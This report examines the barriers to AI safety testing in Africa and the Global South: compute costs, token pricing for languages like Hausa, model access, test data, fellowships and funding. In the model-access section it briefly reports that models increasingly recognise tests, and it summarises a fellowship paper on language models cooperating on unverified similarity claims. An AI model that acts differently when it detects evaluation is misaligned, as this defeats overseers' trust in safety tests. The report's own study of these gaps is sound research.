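The best-known figure on Africa's computing shortage is that only 5 per cent of its AI talent has the computing power it needs. It comes from Tsado and Lee (2024), *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power it needs*, a guest post on the website of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), though people usually attribute it to UNDP itself. Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa, and Lee founded Zindi, an online network of data scientists.

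A post on usage data for 11,000 Zindi members reported that 1 per cent had specialised processors (GPUs) in their own offices, 4 per cent paid for GPUs in the cloud, and 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits. Most of the cloud users could afford only about $1,000 a month, which according to the post bought roughly two hours a day on an ageing Nvidia A100. If that isn't enough for serious work, the share with adequate computing power is closer to 1 per cent than 5.

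The figure could also be wrong in the other direction. Members of an online network aren't a random sample of African AI researchers, and many of them may not need a GPU for their work. The post's prices are also hard to reconcile. One is $1,000 a month for two hours a day, or about $17 an hour, and another is $5,000 a month for five hours a day, or about $33 an hour. Tsado and Lee were also arguing for investment in African computing, which gave them a reason to present the shortage starkly. Later publications have repeated the figure without these details. UNDP's *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution* applies it to "AI innovators", and Adan and colleagues cite it as UNDP's own.

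*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 75 per cent of the world's supercomputers are in the Global North and less than 1 per cent are in Africa. UNDP puts Africa's share of data-centre capacity below 2 per cent. These figures understate the computing power Africans can use, because they cover only where machines are located, and a researcher in Nigeria can rent a processor in Frankfurt. No equivalent of the Zindi analysis seems to exist for Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

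#### How much memory a large model needs

Whether the shortage of computing affects the Hausa team depends on the test. If the team sends prompts to a closed model over the internet, a laptop is enough because the model runs on the developer's computers. If the team wants to run an open-weight model and study its internal workings, it needs to own or rent GPUs.

A model's parameters have to fit in the processors' memory. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each need about 1,000 gigabytes, but a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors has only 640 gigabytes.

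| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory (gigabytes) | 80-gigabyte processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 2 | 140 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 | 7 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 | 13 |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 | 25 |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text of the conversation. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* put the price of a top processor at $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024. At that price, thirteen cost $260,000 to $390,000, not including servers, cooling and a generator for power cuts.

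Storing each parameter in half a byte would let the trillion-parameter model fit on one eight-processor server. But this rounds the parameters, which can change the model's behavior, so the team would have to check that the compressed model still refuses the same Hausa requests as the original.

Small models are far cheaper to study, and useful work can take little processing time. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that works on speech recognition, used about 20 GPU-hours for one of the studies that Adan and colleagues examined.

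Programmes that provide computing power don't necessarily reach safety researchers. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) offered six months of cloud credits and mentoring to 20 established AI ventures and 100 early-stage ones. A university team testing whether someone else's model is dangerous isn't a venture, and the programme was meant to help people build and use AI.

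### The cost of a test

Developers charge for access to closed models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The cost of a test is roughly the total number of tokens in its prompts and replies multiplied by the price per token. Models often split words in low-resource languages into more tokens than English words, because developers designed the splitting for languages with plenty of digital text. If the Hausa version of a test needs three times as many tokens as the English version, it costs three times as much.

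The ratio of three is only an assumption, since the actual ratio varies by language and model. There is better evidence that using low-resource languages costs more. Adan and colleagues cite research by Solatorio and others, who found that speakers of these languages pay more for the same amount of useful output. Providers also set prices in US dollars, so the test becomes even more expensive when the naira falls.

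The total cost can be tiny or substantial. In an invented but plausible example, an English prompt and its reply together use 500 tokens, and a million tokens cost $10.

| Test | English | Hausa, at three times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one model, once | $5 | $15 |
| 1,000 prompts, ten models, ten repetitions, four times a year | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 1,000 long tasks for an AI agent, a million English tokens each | $10,000 | $30,000 |

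The $10 difference in the top row is too small to stop a team from running the test. Paying people to check the replies would cost much more. If three native speakers spend two minutes each on every answer, 1,000 answers take 100 hours. The extra tokens start to matter when the team repeats the test for every new model, or tests agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. But much of the text in an agent test is code or English web pages. If half of the original tokens stay in English, the total only doubles, and the Hausa test costs $20,000.

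### Access to the model

Researchers with an ordinary customer account have only black-box access, so they can measure how often a model gives harmful answers but can seldom tell why. Suppose the model refuses a request in English but answers it in Hausa. It may not have recognised the Hausa request as dangerous, or its training to refuse may not have carried over from English. Better Hausa data might fix the first problem, while the second calls for safety training in Hausa. Researchers with white-box access could compare the model's internal activity on the two versions and might learn which explanation is right.

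Five of the twelve projects that Adan and colleagues studied measured what models can do in African languages. None of these five projects describes having access to a proprietary model's internal workings or to a pre-release version. Their evidence on those models therefore came too late to influence the release. Researchers who probe models also risk losing access or facing legal threats, presumably because testing a model with harmful requests looks like misuse.

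Outsiders also know less about how developers build the models than they did two years ago. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was one of the major gaps. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* attributes part of this secrecy to developers' fear of copyright claims. As a result, the Hausa team doesn't know how much Hausa the model learned from, or whether the test prompts were in its training data.

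According to the *2026 International AI Safety Report*, models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. A team that sees only a model's answers has few ways to check whether the model recognised the test.

Most of these problems also affect university researchers in rich countries. Few academic evaluations anywhere would meet every condition of the independent testing standard that Adan and colleagues use. More money wouldn't necessarily give the Hausa team access to a closed model's internal workings, because developers decide who sees them. The team could study an open-weight model instead, but it would need the processors, and its findings may not hold for the closed model that people around it are using.

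### Test data

The team could translate an English test into Hausa, as several African projects have done. Adan and colleagues describe AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages but has many tasks adapted from English. When a model does badly on such a task, it's hard to know whether the model or the adaptation is at fault. IrokoBench used human translators, which reduces the problem, but even a perfect translation covers only the dangers in the English test.

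Writing new prompts takes longer, and a small set gives imprecise results. If a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 prompts, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 4 to 16 per cent. With 1,000 prompts and the same rate of harmful answers, the range is 8 to 12 per cent. A team with only 100 prompts might not notice if an update doubled the rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The team also needs people to check the answers, partly because adding prompts doesn't correct for a scorer that consistently misreads Hausa.

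Real questions from patients or bank customers would make better prompts than invented ones, but the records are hard to get. A 2024 United Nations report on the AI Hub for Sustainable Development describes African data as plentiful but fragmented, with agencies using different formats and many datasets incomplete. Only 36 of 54 African countries had data protection rules. In the others, hospitals may be reluctant to share records because no law sets out how researchers must handle them.

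Dialects divide the data further. Stanford HAI describes a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning on which several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy when researchers switched from the standard language to a regional dialect. Hausa also varies among its speakers in Nigeria and Niger, so one set of prompts may not represent them all.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) traces the AI resources available for 6,003 languages and finds that a few dominant languages are pulling away from the rest despite efforts to help the others catch up. Testing the safety of language tools takes different resources from building them. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, 2026) classifies African languages by how ready they are for inclusion in safety tests, based on available text and other resources, performance on existing benchmarks,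 number of speakers and support in national AI policy. Policy support seems an odd criterion, because a language without it may be the one that most needs testing.

### A lasting institution

Even if the team overcomes all these problems and publishes its results, the developer may release a new model a few months later, and fewer and fewer people will use the one the team tested. To repeat the test on the new model, the team needs the same people and another round of funding.

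All twelve projects in the study by Adan and colleagues ran on temporary resources. IrokoBench used credits from five sources, each with its own application and time limit. None of the projects has a documented permanent team with its own computing power and several years to monitor AI systems in Africa. Kenya's AI safety institute comes closest, with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power.

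Governments also have little local research to guide AI policy. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) calls this a key bottleneck on the continent. It proposes a permanent regional task force, partly because countries may need two years or more to build national bodies. Countries could share the cost of a regional body, but it would have to choose among hundreds of languages and dozens of governments' priorities, so a test in one language, such as Hausa, might not be a high priority.

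#### The 26.8 per cent figure

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed (26.8 per cent) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the 2024 edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, whose researchers counted any country where they found government frameworks, government actions or work by non-state actors in this area.

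Some of this evidence is weaker than the phrase "concrete activity" implies. Kenya was the only country with all three kinds, and the framework that Segun and colleagues describe is a passage in its Digital Masterplan on the need for a future AI strategy that would ensure safety. A country could also qualify through the work of a non-state group alone. The figure suggests that most of the countries assessed had very little activity of any kind, but it doesn't show that 11 governments were testing AI systems or that their researchers had the means to do so.

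The second edition of the index, from July 2026, is structured differently and has no directly comparable figure. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the index, gives Africa an average of 22 out of 100 for responsible AI overall, against about 35 worldwide. Latin America has some of the highest-scoring countries in the Global South, including Brazil (63) and Chile (62), which both score above the United States (53). Singapore (45) is the only South or Southeast Asian country in Asia's top five, and Nigeria (46) has the highest score in Africa.

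The index's scores are a poor guide to research capacity, since the United States has far more safety researchers and computing power than Brazil. They need careful interpretation even as a measure of policy, because the index found evidence of implementation for only 45 per cent of active frameworks in the Global South.

### Whether training would be enough

Technology companies have invested in AI skills courses across Africa, Latin America and Asia. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found no evidence that this training helps countries produce significant AI models. It found only limited evidence that investment in infrastructure helps, and did not determine whether new computing centres would attract talent or stand idle for lack of experts.

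This objection to training is weaker than it sounds, because the report examined whether countries go on to build important models, which is a poor measure of success for safety research. The Hausa team doesn't want to build a model, and a course in general AI skills may not teach anyone how to test one. Nobody has measured the effects of training well, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it fails.

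The *2026 International AI Safety Report* has a narrower scope than its predecessor. The 2025 report had a section on the research gap between countries under systemic risks, but the 2026 executive summary lists only labour markets and human autonomy there. It contains no new evidence on training that would resolve the question.

The South African team behind SAfriSenti, a language-technology project, used its university's hardware and some rented processing time, with no outside funding. Adan and colleagues rate the project's independence as high, although its reliance on volunteers to label the data limited its size. The Hausa team could probably do something similar. Its basic test needs a laptop, about $15 of model access, a good set of prompts and skilled people, so training might well be enough to get it started. But training won't provide the thirteen processors needed to examine the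 inner workings of a trillion-parameter model, or a salary for someone to repeat the test next year.

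## Training programmes and fellowships

People who want to run tests like the Hausa team's can learn how in a short programme outside a university degree. Most of these programmes combine a reading course with a mentored research project. The best known get far more applicants than they can take. Placing graduates in paid work seems to be harder than attracting applicants, though hardly anyone publishes figures on it.

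### From student to researcher

Over 1,000 people applied to the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town, and it took ten, according to its organisers' appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The fellowship's *Referral Form* offered $200 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!*, which sought people with strong programming and machine-learning backgrounds, offered $2,000 for a successful referral. These programmes may therefore have trouble finding the candidates they want, even though many people apply.

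Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* sets out a reading course of twelve weekly classes for ILINA's 2025 students, beginning with what a computer is. Nine classes cover AI safety governance, including whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, how audits work and who should pay when a system does harm. The other three teach students to choose a research question, review the evidence and write up their work. Abungu asks students to read each text before getting an AI system to summarise it. He also warns that the course refers mostly to the United States and the European Union. His own paper on why the Global South should care about advanced AI is optional reading.

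ILINA's fellows then do a project of their own. In 2026 this runs from August to November and takes at least 20 hours a week, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website. The suggested subjects in the ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* include whistleblower protection and the effect of European AI law on the Global South. Fellows can also design and run tests of how people could misuse a model, for example for manipulation or in healthcare, which is close to what the Hausa team needs.

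After completing a programme, a fellow should publish something and find a job. The clearest figures on where people drop out come from Condor Camp South Africa, which 24 people attended in November 2024. In their report on Manifund, the organisers write that eight participants applied for entry-level positions such as fellowships. All eight passed the initial screening and two reached later stages, but the organisers don't say whether either got a place. The largest loss came before selection, because the other 16 participants hadn't applied, though some may have had other plans. Six participants were building AI safety groups at two South African universities.

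The organisers also asked participants what was keeping them from a career in AI safety. Before the camp, 15 people named a lack of knowledge, and afterwards 8 did. The number who named funding rose from 5 to 10, perhaps because they learned at the camp how few paid positions there are.

The organisers calculated both sets of percentages in this survey out of 25 respondents, but their satisfaction scores are consistent with only 18. If the same 18 answered the closing questions about careers, worry about knowledge fell from 60 to 44 per cent, rather than the reported 32, and worry about funding rose from 20 to 56 per cent. Uncertainty about career paths, which the organisers report as falling by 12 points, would not have changed.

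### How the designs differ

| Programme | Length | Mentoring | Pay and place | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Junior Research Fellowship | Three months of seminars, then a four-month part-time project | Personal mentor | $5,000; remote, with some meetings in person | Running |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | Three months, full-time | Senior researchers, mostly at foreign institutions, and local research managers | $3,000 a month and housing; Cape Town | First cohort finished in April |
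| Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship | Three to six months, full-time | Staff of the host organisation | Salary and living costs; at the host's office | Applications closed in December 2024; later rounds unclear |
| LATAM Research Fellowship | 12 weeks | One hour a week | Not specified | Proposed; no published results known |
| AI Safety Nepal | Five-week course, then three months for the best projects | Local researchers and engineers | No stipend specified; in person in Nepal | Raising money |

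The ILINA Program's stipend is smaller than Cape Town's, partly because ILINA's fellows work part-time. In 2024 the program paid $3,500 for about three months at 20 hours a week, and it now pays $5,000 for four months. Both come to between $14 and $15 an hour, not counting seminar time, so the hourly rate hardly changed. A full-time fellow in Cape Town got about $17 an hour, plus housing.

ILINA's organisers think their stipend is too low. They appealed on Manifund for money to pay each fellow $12,000, which they say is in line with other fellowships on catastrophic AI risk, but were still $79,950 short. For the same hours, $12,000 would come to about $34 an hour, twice the Cape Town rate. A better argument for the increase is that a graduate can't easily live on $5,000 over seven months of seminars and project work, and someone who takes a second job may not finish.

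The LATAM Research Fellowship's founders planned to recruit seven mentors, each to lead a team. Each team would get 12 hours of its mentor's time, at an hour a week for 12 weeks. That may be enough for a literature review on AI law, but it seems very little for someone learning to run experiments, who can lose a week to a programming error that a colleague at the next desk would spot in minutes.

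AI Safety Nepal is one of the cheaper programmes. Its founders asked on Manifund for $5,527 to run a five-week discussion course in groups of five, and $5,500 to support three to five of the resulting projects for another three months. The whole programme would cost little more than half as much as one Cape Town fellow. More than 70 people applied for its opening event within a week, and the organisers accepted 50. Over 85 per cent of those said they were interested in a longer course, but that does not show how many would attend for five weeks. The organisers were still $8,118 short of their fundraising goal, and the course has no results yet.

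Apart Research, which runs research competitions, held a weekend Global South AI Safety Hackathon in 2026 with local groups in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. AI Safety México hosted it in Mérida and Guadalajara and also accepted remote participants. According to *Running two AI safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, almost none of the Mexican participants had done AI safety research before, but one of their projects, on protecting a middle-sized country's control over its AI, won a place in Apart's fellowship.

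*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* reports that 24 people were still working at the hub on the last day, which was also a national election day. They won 4 of the hackathon's 13 awards, from a field of 216 entries. One winning team had built a dataset of attacks in which illegal armed groups in Colombia used modified commercial drones. A weekend hackathon is too short to train researchers, but it is a cheap way to find people who know about a local danger and can turn that knowledge into data.

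### The Cape Town fellowship in numbers

AI Safety South Africa, which Leo Hyams founded and directs, trains people in southern Africa to work on AI risk. It has run two introductory courses with over 100 participants each. From January to April 2026 it ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship with the University of Cape Town and two foreign partners. One was the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and people can cooperate. The other was PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety.

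The organisers chose Cape Town because it costs less than London or California, and because some foreign researchers can't easily get visas for Britain or the United States. They estimate the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow.

| Item | Share | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Travel, meals and retreat | 12% | $2,460 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers | 9% | $1,845 |
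| Fee to the charity that handles the money | 8% | $1,640 |
| Reserve | 6% | $1,230 |
| Other operations and souvenirs | 5% | $1,025 |
| Office and compute | 4% | $820 |

The budget includes no pay for mentors, who presumably volunteered or were paid by their employers. It allocates only $410 per fellow for compute, but the cloud company Lambda also supplied processors, so the compute each fellow used was probably worth more. A programme that had to pay for mentors and all its compute would cost more than $20,500 per fellow.

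The organisers first had money for six fellows, or about $123,000. They thought six were too few to learn from each other and wanted 12 to 15. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, which would have cost $246,000 at the same rate. The organisers ended up with ten fellows, or $205,000 at that rate, although the cost per fellow may have fallen as the group grew because ten people can share a research manager almost as easily as six.

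The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Six of these countries are outside Africa, so if each fellow counts towards one country, at most four fellows were from African countries, and the fellowship did more to bring researchers to Africa than to train African researchers.

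#### What the fellows produced

At least two projects became papers within four months of the programme's end, though neither seems to have been peer reviewed yet. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They told each model how similar it was to its opponent, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine always betrayed a completely dissimilar opponent and always cooperated with an identical one. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed its opponent at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and stopped cooperating above that.

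The experiment took ten samples per decision, which is enough to detect a switch from never to always but not a small change. Its most worrying result is that the Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A dishonest agent might therefore win their cooperation just by claiming to be like them.

The other paper, *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), presents a public website the researchers built where AI agents take part in political discussions on behalf of absent users. It had hosted 140 discussions when they wrote. Opinions that agents wrote from their general memory of the user were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 on a measure where identical texts score 1. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. This suggests that the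 agents were partly expressing the model's view in place of the user's, although only 33 of the opinions came from interviews.

The two papers are respectable work for three months, but neither is about African languages or institutions. The research agenda came mainly from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also provided funding. The fellowship built capacity for research on cooperative AI, but the papers contain no evidence that it made anyone better at finding out how a model fails in a South African clinic.

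The fellows met local researchers in March, when they presented their work at a Stellenbosch University workshop that the Policy Innovation Lab co-hosted. Gray Manicom, a researcher at the lab, was studying how to adapt models to African contexts by examining the models' internal workings.

#### Where the fellows went

Hyams said the programme had produced "phenomenal outcomes". The Cooperative AI Foundation's account, published in June 2026, describes the fellows' research but not the jobs they took afterwards, though two months was probably too early to tell.

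The city's next large programme is for more experienced people. PIBBSS plans to bring about 20 researchers to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, on the same $3,000 a month with housing and a return flight. PIBBSS accepts applicants from every country but mainly wants people who have a doctorate or are working towards one, so a recent graduate of ILINA's seminar would find it hard to get in.

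### Placing people abroad or employing them at home

Impact Academy sends its fellows to where the jobs are, at organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California, and those who do well may stay on full-time. GovAI's London fellowship in early 2027 pays £12,000 for 12 weeks and sponsors a temporary work visa, according to Opportunities for Youth's *DC Fellowship 2025-26 by GovAI* (2026). Fellows there can learn from people whose job is to test frontier models or advise governments, which is an advantage over reading courses.

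Fellows who go abroad may not come back, and Wiaterek and colleagues argue that Africa needs its own experts to deal with AI risks and have more influence in international negotiations. Some people who leave still help those at home. Abungu coordinates ILINA alongside his doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, and a Colombian research engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk at the Bogotá event remotely. Two examples are too few to tell how often this happens.

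Graduates who stay in their home countries face the problem of finding work there. The Cape Town organisers pointed to growing demand for safety researchers at three South African universities but did not say how many posts there were. The local community is still small. The fellowship's closing event drew more than 80 guests, but only 15 people went to the end-of-year meeting announced in AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks*.

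A funder could also pay salaries instead of funding a fellowship. The estimated $205,000 for ten fellows would employ five researchers for a year at $3,000 a month each and leave $25,000 for equipment and model access. Researchers on one-year contracts could repeat a Hausa test on each new model, which fellows who leave after three months can't do. This only works after somebody has paid to train the researchers. In a place like Cape Town, which has now trained some people, the next $205,000 would probably do more good as salaries than as another round of fellowships.

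#### Remote or in residence

Remote programmes require no visas or rent, and they reach people who can't move for three months, such as parents and those with jobs. In 2024 ILINA offered its seminar in person in Nairobi and online for the rest of Africa, but it hasn't published a comparison of the two groups' results.

There is little evidence that residential fellowships work better than remote ones. In its review of a 2024 fellowship in London, PIBBSS quotes a fellow who found a shared AI safety office better than working from home or from an ordinary office. Six of eight mentors rated their fellows' results at 7 out of 10 or higher, but there was no remote group for comparison. The review also listed support after the fellowship as an area to improve, which a shared office doesn't provide once fellows have left.

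Living in Cape Town gave each fellow nine other fellows and a research manager on site, but not necessarily in-person contact with their mentors, who worked at places such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind. A cheaper version might bring fellows together for the first two weeks, when they choose a question and set up their software, and let them finish at home. Local groups could then offer them a desk and company.

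### What the outcome data can show

Most programmes report their successes without saying how many people they trained. ILINA's organisers write that former participants have joined GovAI's research fellowship and work at leading AI governance organisations, but don't say how many. Hyams reports helping at least ten people make major career decisions in favour of AI safety, including a fellow of MATS, a research training programme. If all ten took AI Safety South Africa's introductory courses, they make up about 5 per cent of the 200 or more people who took the two courses, which is a reasonable share for introductory training.

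All these figures come from organisations that were trying to raise money or attract applicants. Even if they are accurate, it's hard to know how much difference the training made. The Cape Town fellowship accepted about one applicant in a hundred, and people who pass that sort of selection often do well without help.

Suppose, as an invented example, that seven of the ten fellows have safety jobs a year later, and so do five of the ten applicants ranked just below them. Dividing the programme's $205,000 cost by seven gives about $29,000 per job, but the fellowship accounts for perhaps two of those jobs, at over $100,000 each. It may account for none, since a difference of two between groups of ten could easily be luck.

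None of the programmes has published such a comparison. It would take little work, because organisers already have the names of the people they rejected. The Cape Town organisers could write to their 50 strongest rejected applicants next April to ask what they are doing, and repeat this with each later cohort until the sample is large enough to draw conclusions from.

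## Who pays for the research

Foreign development agencies and foreign philanthropies concerned about catastrophic risk pay for much of the work described so far. The agencies want AI to help poor countries without doing harm, while the philanthropies want more people to work on preventing a disaster. Some groups also raise small sums from individual donors online, and a few governments pay for safety research directly.

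### Development agencies

The best-documented programme is Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D). Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, started it in Africa in 2020 with Sweden's aid agency. The first phase was worth CAD20 million, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) joined for the second phase. According to AI4D, IDRC and the FCDO announced that phase at the Bletchley summit as a £38 million partnership. An extension to Asia has brought the total to £63.6 million, of which Britain pays £53 million. The partnership runs until March 2029.

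IDRC proposes the plans and manages the grants. An executive committee with one senior staff member from each agency approves the plans and budgets, according to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), a review of the second phase's first year. The committee does not include grantees.

IDRC often decides the subject before researchers apply. The University of Cape Town's *Call for concept notes* describes an IDRC call for research on how AI affects jobs, productivity and inequality in Africa. Teams could propose their own studies within that subject, but a study of whether a model gives dangerous answers in Hausa would not have qualified.

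In that first year, AI4D set up or expanded 12 university labs in 11 African countries, though those in Nigeria and Ethiopia had not yet opened. It also supported three policy centres and several networks for health, farming and gender. FCDO credits grantees with informing 11 policies and gave the programme an A+. But the officials who run the programme for FCDO also led the review, and some targets were too low to be informative. For example, the target for policymakers taking part in research was 20, and the total was 66. None of the indicators counts how many AI systems researchers tested or how many failures they found.

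FCDO plans to judge AI4D's effect on policy by how many countries in Africa and Asia improve their score on the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which AI4D supports. The index's second edition has a different structure from the first, so a country's score could rise because the method changed.

### Using AI and studying its safety

Most of the projects FCDO describes are useful tools. A team in Ghana trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats, and it identified mosquitoes correctly 92 per cent of the time. The University of Embu in Kenya built BESHTE, a chatbot that talks to young people about HIV testing in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Kenyan slang. About 500 students had used it.

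Measuring how often BESHTE gives wrong advice about HIV in Sheng, and whether teenagers act on that advice, would be safety research, whereas building it is a use of AI. FCDO reports the number of users but no error rate. BESHTE's developers have since joined a mentoring scheme on responsible AI, which may lead them to measure the error rate. The *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI*, which runs the scheme, has CAD1.98 million from IDRC over 48 months to help developers expand their tools responsibly.

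The American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences pays for a fellowship that is entirely about learning to use AI in fields such as biology. Nothing in the programme requires fellows to study how AI fails. Tunska's *Imperial selected by Schmidt Sciences as partner in Global Fellowship Programme* describes how researchers from institutions in Africa, India, Brazil and Malaysia will spend a year at Imperial College London and then a year at home without teaching duties. The money covers 24 fellows for two years each. A paid year at home does more for the home university than a three-month fellowship elsewhere. FCDO has a similar programme, *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs*, for work on weather prediction, drugs and crops.

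Some grants are harder to classify as safety research. *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* describes a £2.75 million alliance, including £1 million from FCDO, to test which AI tools bring real benefits in Africa and Asia. A trial comparing clinics with and without an AI assistant, for example, would also be safety research if the researchers counted the patients the assistant harmed as well as those it helped.

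No published figure shows how much of AI4D's money goes to safety. FCDO divides the programme's first-year budget into research and dissemination (86 per cent), running the programme (4.9 per cent) and indirect costs (9.1 per cent), but not by subject. The review also gives each of the programme's aims a weight in the overall grade, such as 23 per cent for evidence on AI governance and its social effects, but these weights do not measure spending.

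### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

AI4D's clearest investment in safety is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, a research centre in Cape Town that IDRC and FCDO fund. UCT opened it with the Global Center on AI Governance in September 2025, as Julius (2025) reports in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* calls it the first AI4D lab devoted to policy and governance.

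The hub concentrates on harm to marginalised groups, especially women and girls targeted with synthetic images or disinformation, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. Most of these are the kind of deployment risk that Orembo wants researchers to study first. The hub also plans a technical course on AI safety and workshops on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

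The British, Canadian and university announcements don't give the hub's budget, although the British one gives a figure for the evidence alliance. Other AI4D grants allow a rough comparison. IDRC lists CAD1 million over 48 months for the *Makerere University Artificial Intelligence for Development Research Lab* in Uganda, and CAD1.7 million over 48 months for UCT's part in the *African Growth and AI Network*, which studies jobs. If the hub's grant is in that range, it is less than 2 per cent of AI4D's budget of over CAD100 million. The share of the whole programme spent on safety could be higher, because other labs may study it too.

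The UCT AI Initiative has published these targets for the hub:

- training for more than 20 researchers from more than seven countries
- at least six interdisciplinary publications, technical innovations and research with affected communities
- influence on policy in at least two African countries

The hub could come close to the training target just by filling its student places. It plans to take 20 students: 15 honours students (in South Africa, honours is a one-year course after a first degree), four master's students and one doctoral student. They would also have to come from enough countries. The policy target looks easy too, since FCDO credits AI4D's other grantees with informing 11 policies in a single year. The UK government also promised that the hub would develop tools to detect risks in several African languages. A target for how many threats such a tool catches in isiZulu, and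 how many harmless messages it wrongly flags, would be a better measure of the hub's research than a count of publications.

The hub has little measurable output so far. By late August 2026 it had advertised a master's fellowship and closed applications. The fellow will work on a 2026–2028 project mapping AI-related harms and governance gaps in Africa, according to the UCT AI Initiative. The initiative's latest news, from May to August, mentions no publications by the hub, and its page still describes the courses and workshops as planned. This pace is not unusual for a new university centre. FCDO counted only two peer-reviewed articles from the whole of AI4D in the first year of its second phase.

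### Philanthropy concerned with catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $294,000 to Cecil Abungu to organise a research fellowship for students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. The fellowship, probably an early form of ILINA, focused on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral priorities). Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the community working on global catastrophic risks.

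A development agency would be unlikely to fund a grant like this one, which went to one organiser to interest young people in a set of ideas, with no promise that they would solve a problem in Kenya or Nigeria. If the grant did lead to ILINA, it seems to have been a reasonable way to find researchers, since Abungu and others from that programme went on to write much of the work on severe AI risk in Africa.

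Three funders with similar concerns paid for the research fellowship in Cape Town. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, they were the foundation itself, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The money covered three-month stays and created no permanent posts.

### Small donors on Manifund

Several of the training programmes sought money on Manifund, where applicants publish their plans and budgets and donors pledge money. Donors are refunded if the project doesn't reach its minimum or Manifund doesn't approve it. People unknown to foundations can apply, but the system works badly for expensive projects. ILINA and AI Safety Nepal had both fallen short of their goals when they last reported.

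One funding appeal came from Alex Hakuzimana, a doctor and health economist who has advised several African governments. He founded the Centre for African AI Risk and Governance (CAIRN), which so far consists mainly of him. He asked for $27,800 to work on the centre full-time from July to December 2026, including $4,000 a month for living expenses. One of his aims is to begin a study of whether public bodies in six African countries are ready to govern AI safely. He had paid for his own AI training and had no outside funding at the time.

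Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), which trains Black researchers in Africa and elsewhere, asked for $350,950 for its first six months, including $144,000 in stipends for 30 part-time fellows and $155,400 for three staff. BASE said it would still run the fellowship with $260,000, but with only 10 to 15 fellows. Each place would then cost more, because salaries and other fixed costs would not fall in proportion.

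### National governments

Canada pays for both safety research and AI in developing countries, but from different budgets. Through its AI safety institute, it is giving $1 million to the Alignment Project, a $29 million British initiative for research on making AI safe and reliable, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Canada has also committed CAD16 million to AI4D, and IDRC is adding CAD1.5 million for computing. This aid money reaches researchers in Nairobi, but it mostly pays for work on subjects other than safety. Some of those researchers want to do the kind of research the Alignment Project funds, but none of that money is set aside for developing countries.

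The French embassy in Ghana gave AI4D's lab in Kumasi €1.03 million for work on responsible AI and on AI in farming, health, energy and education.

At least one government in the Global South pays for safety research too. India funds it through the Safe and Trusted AI part of its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission.

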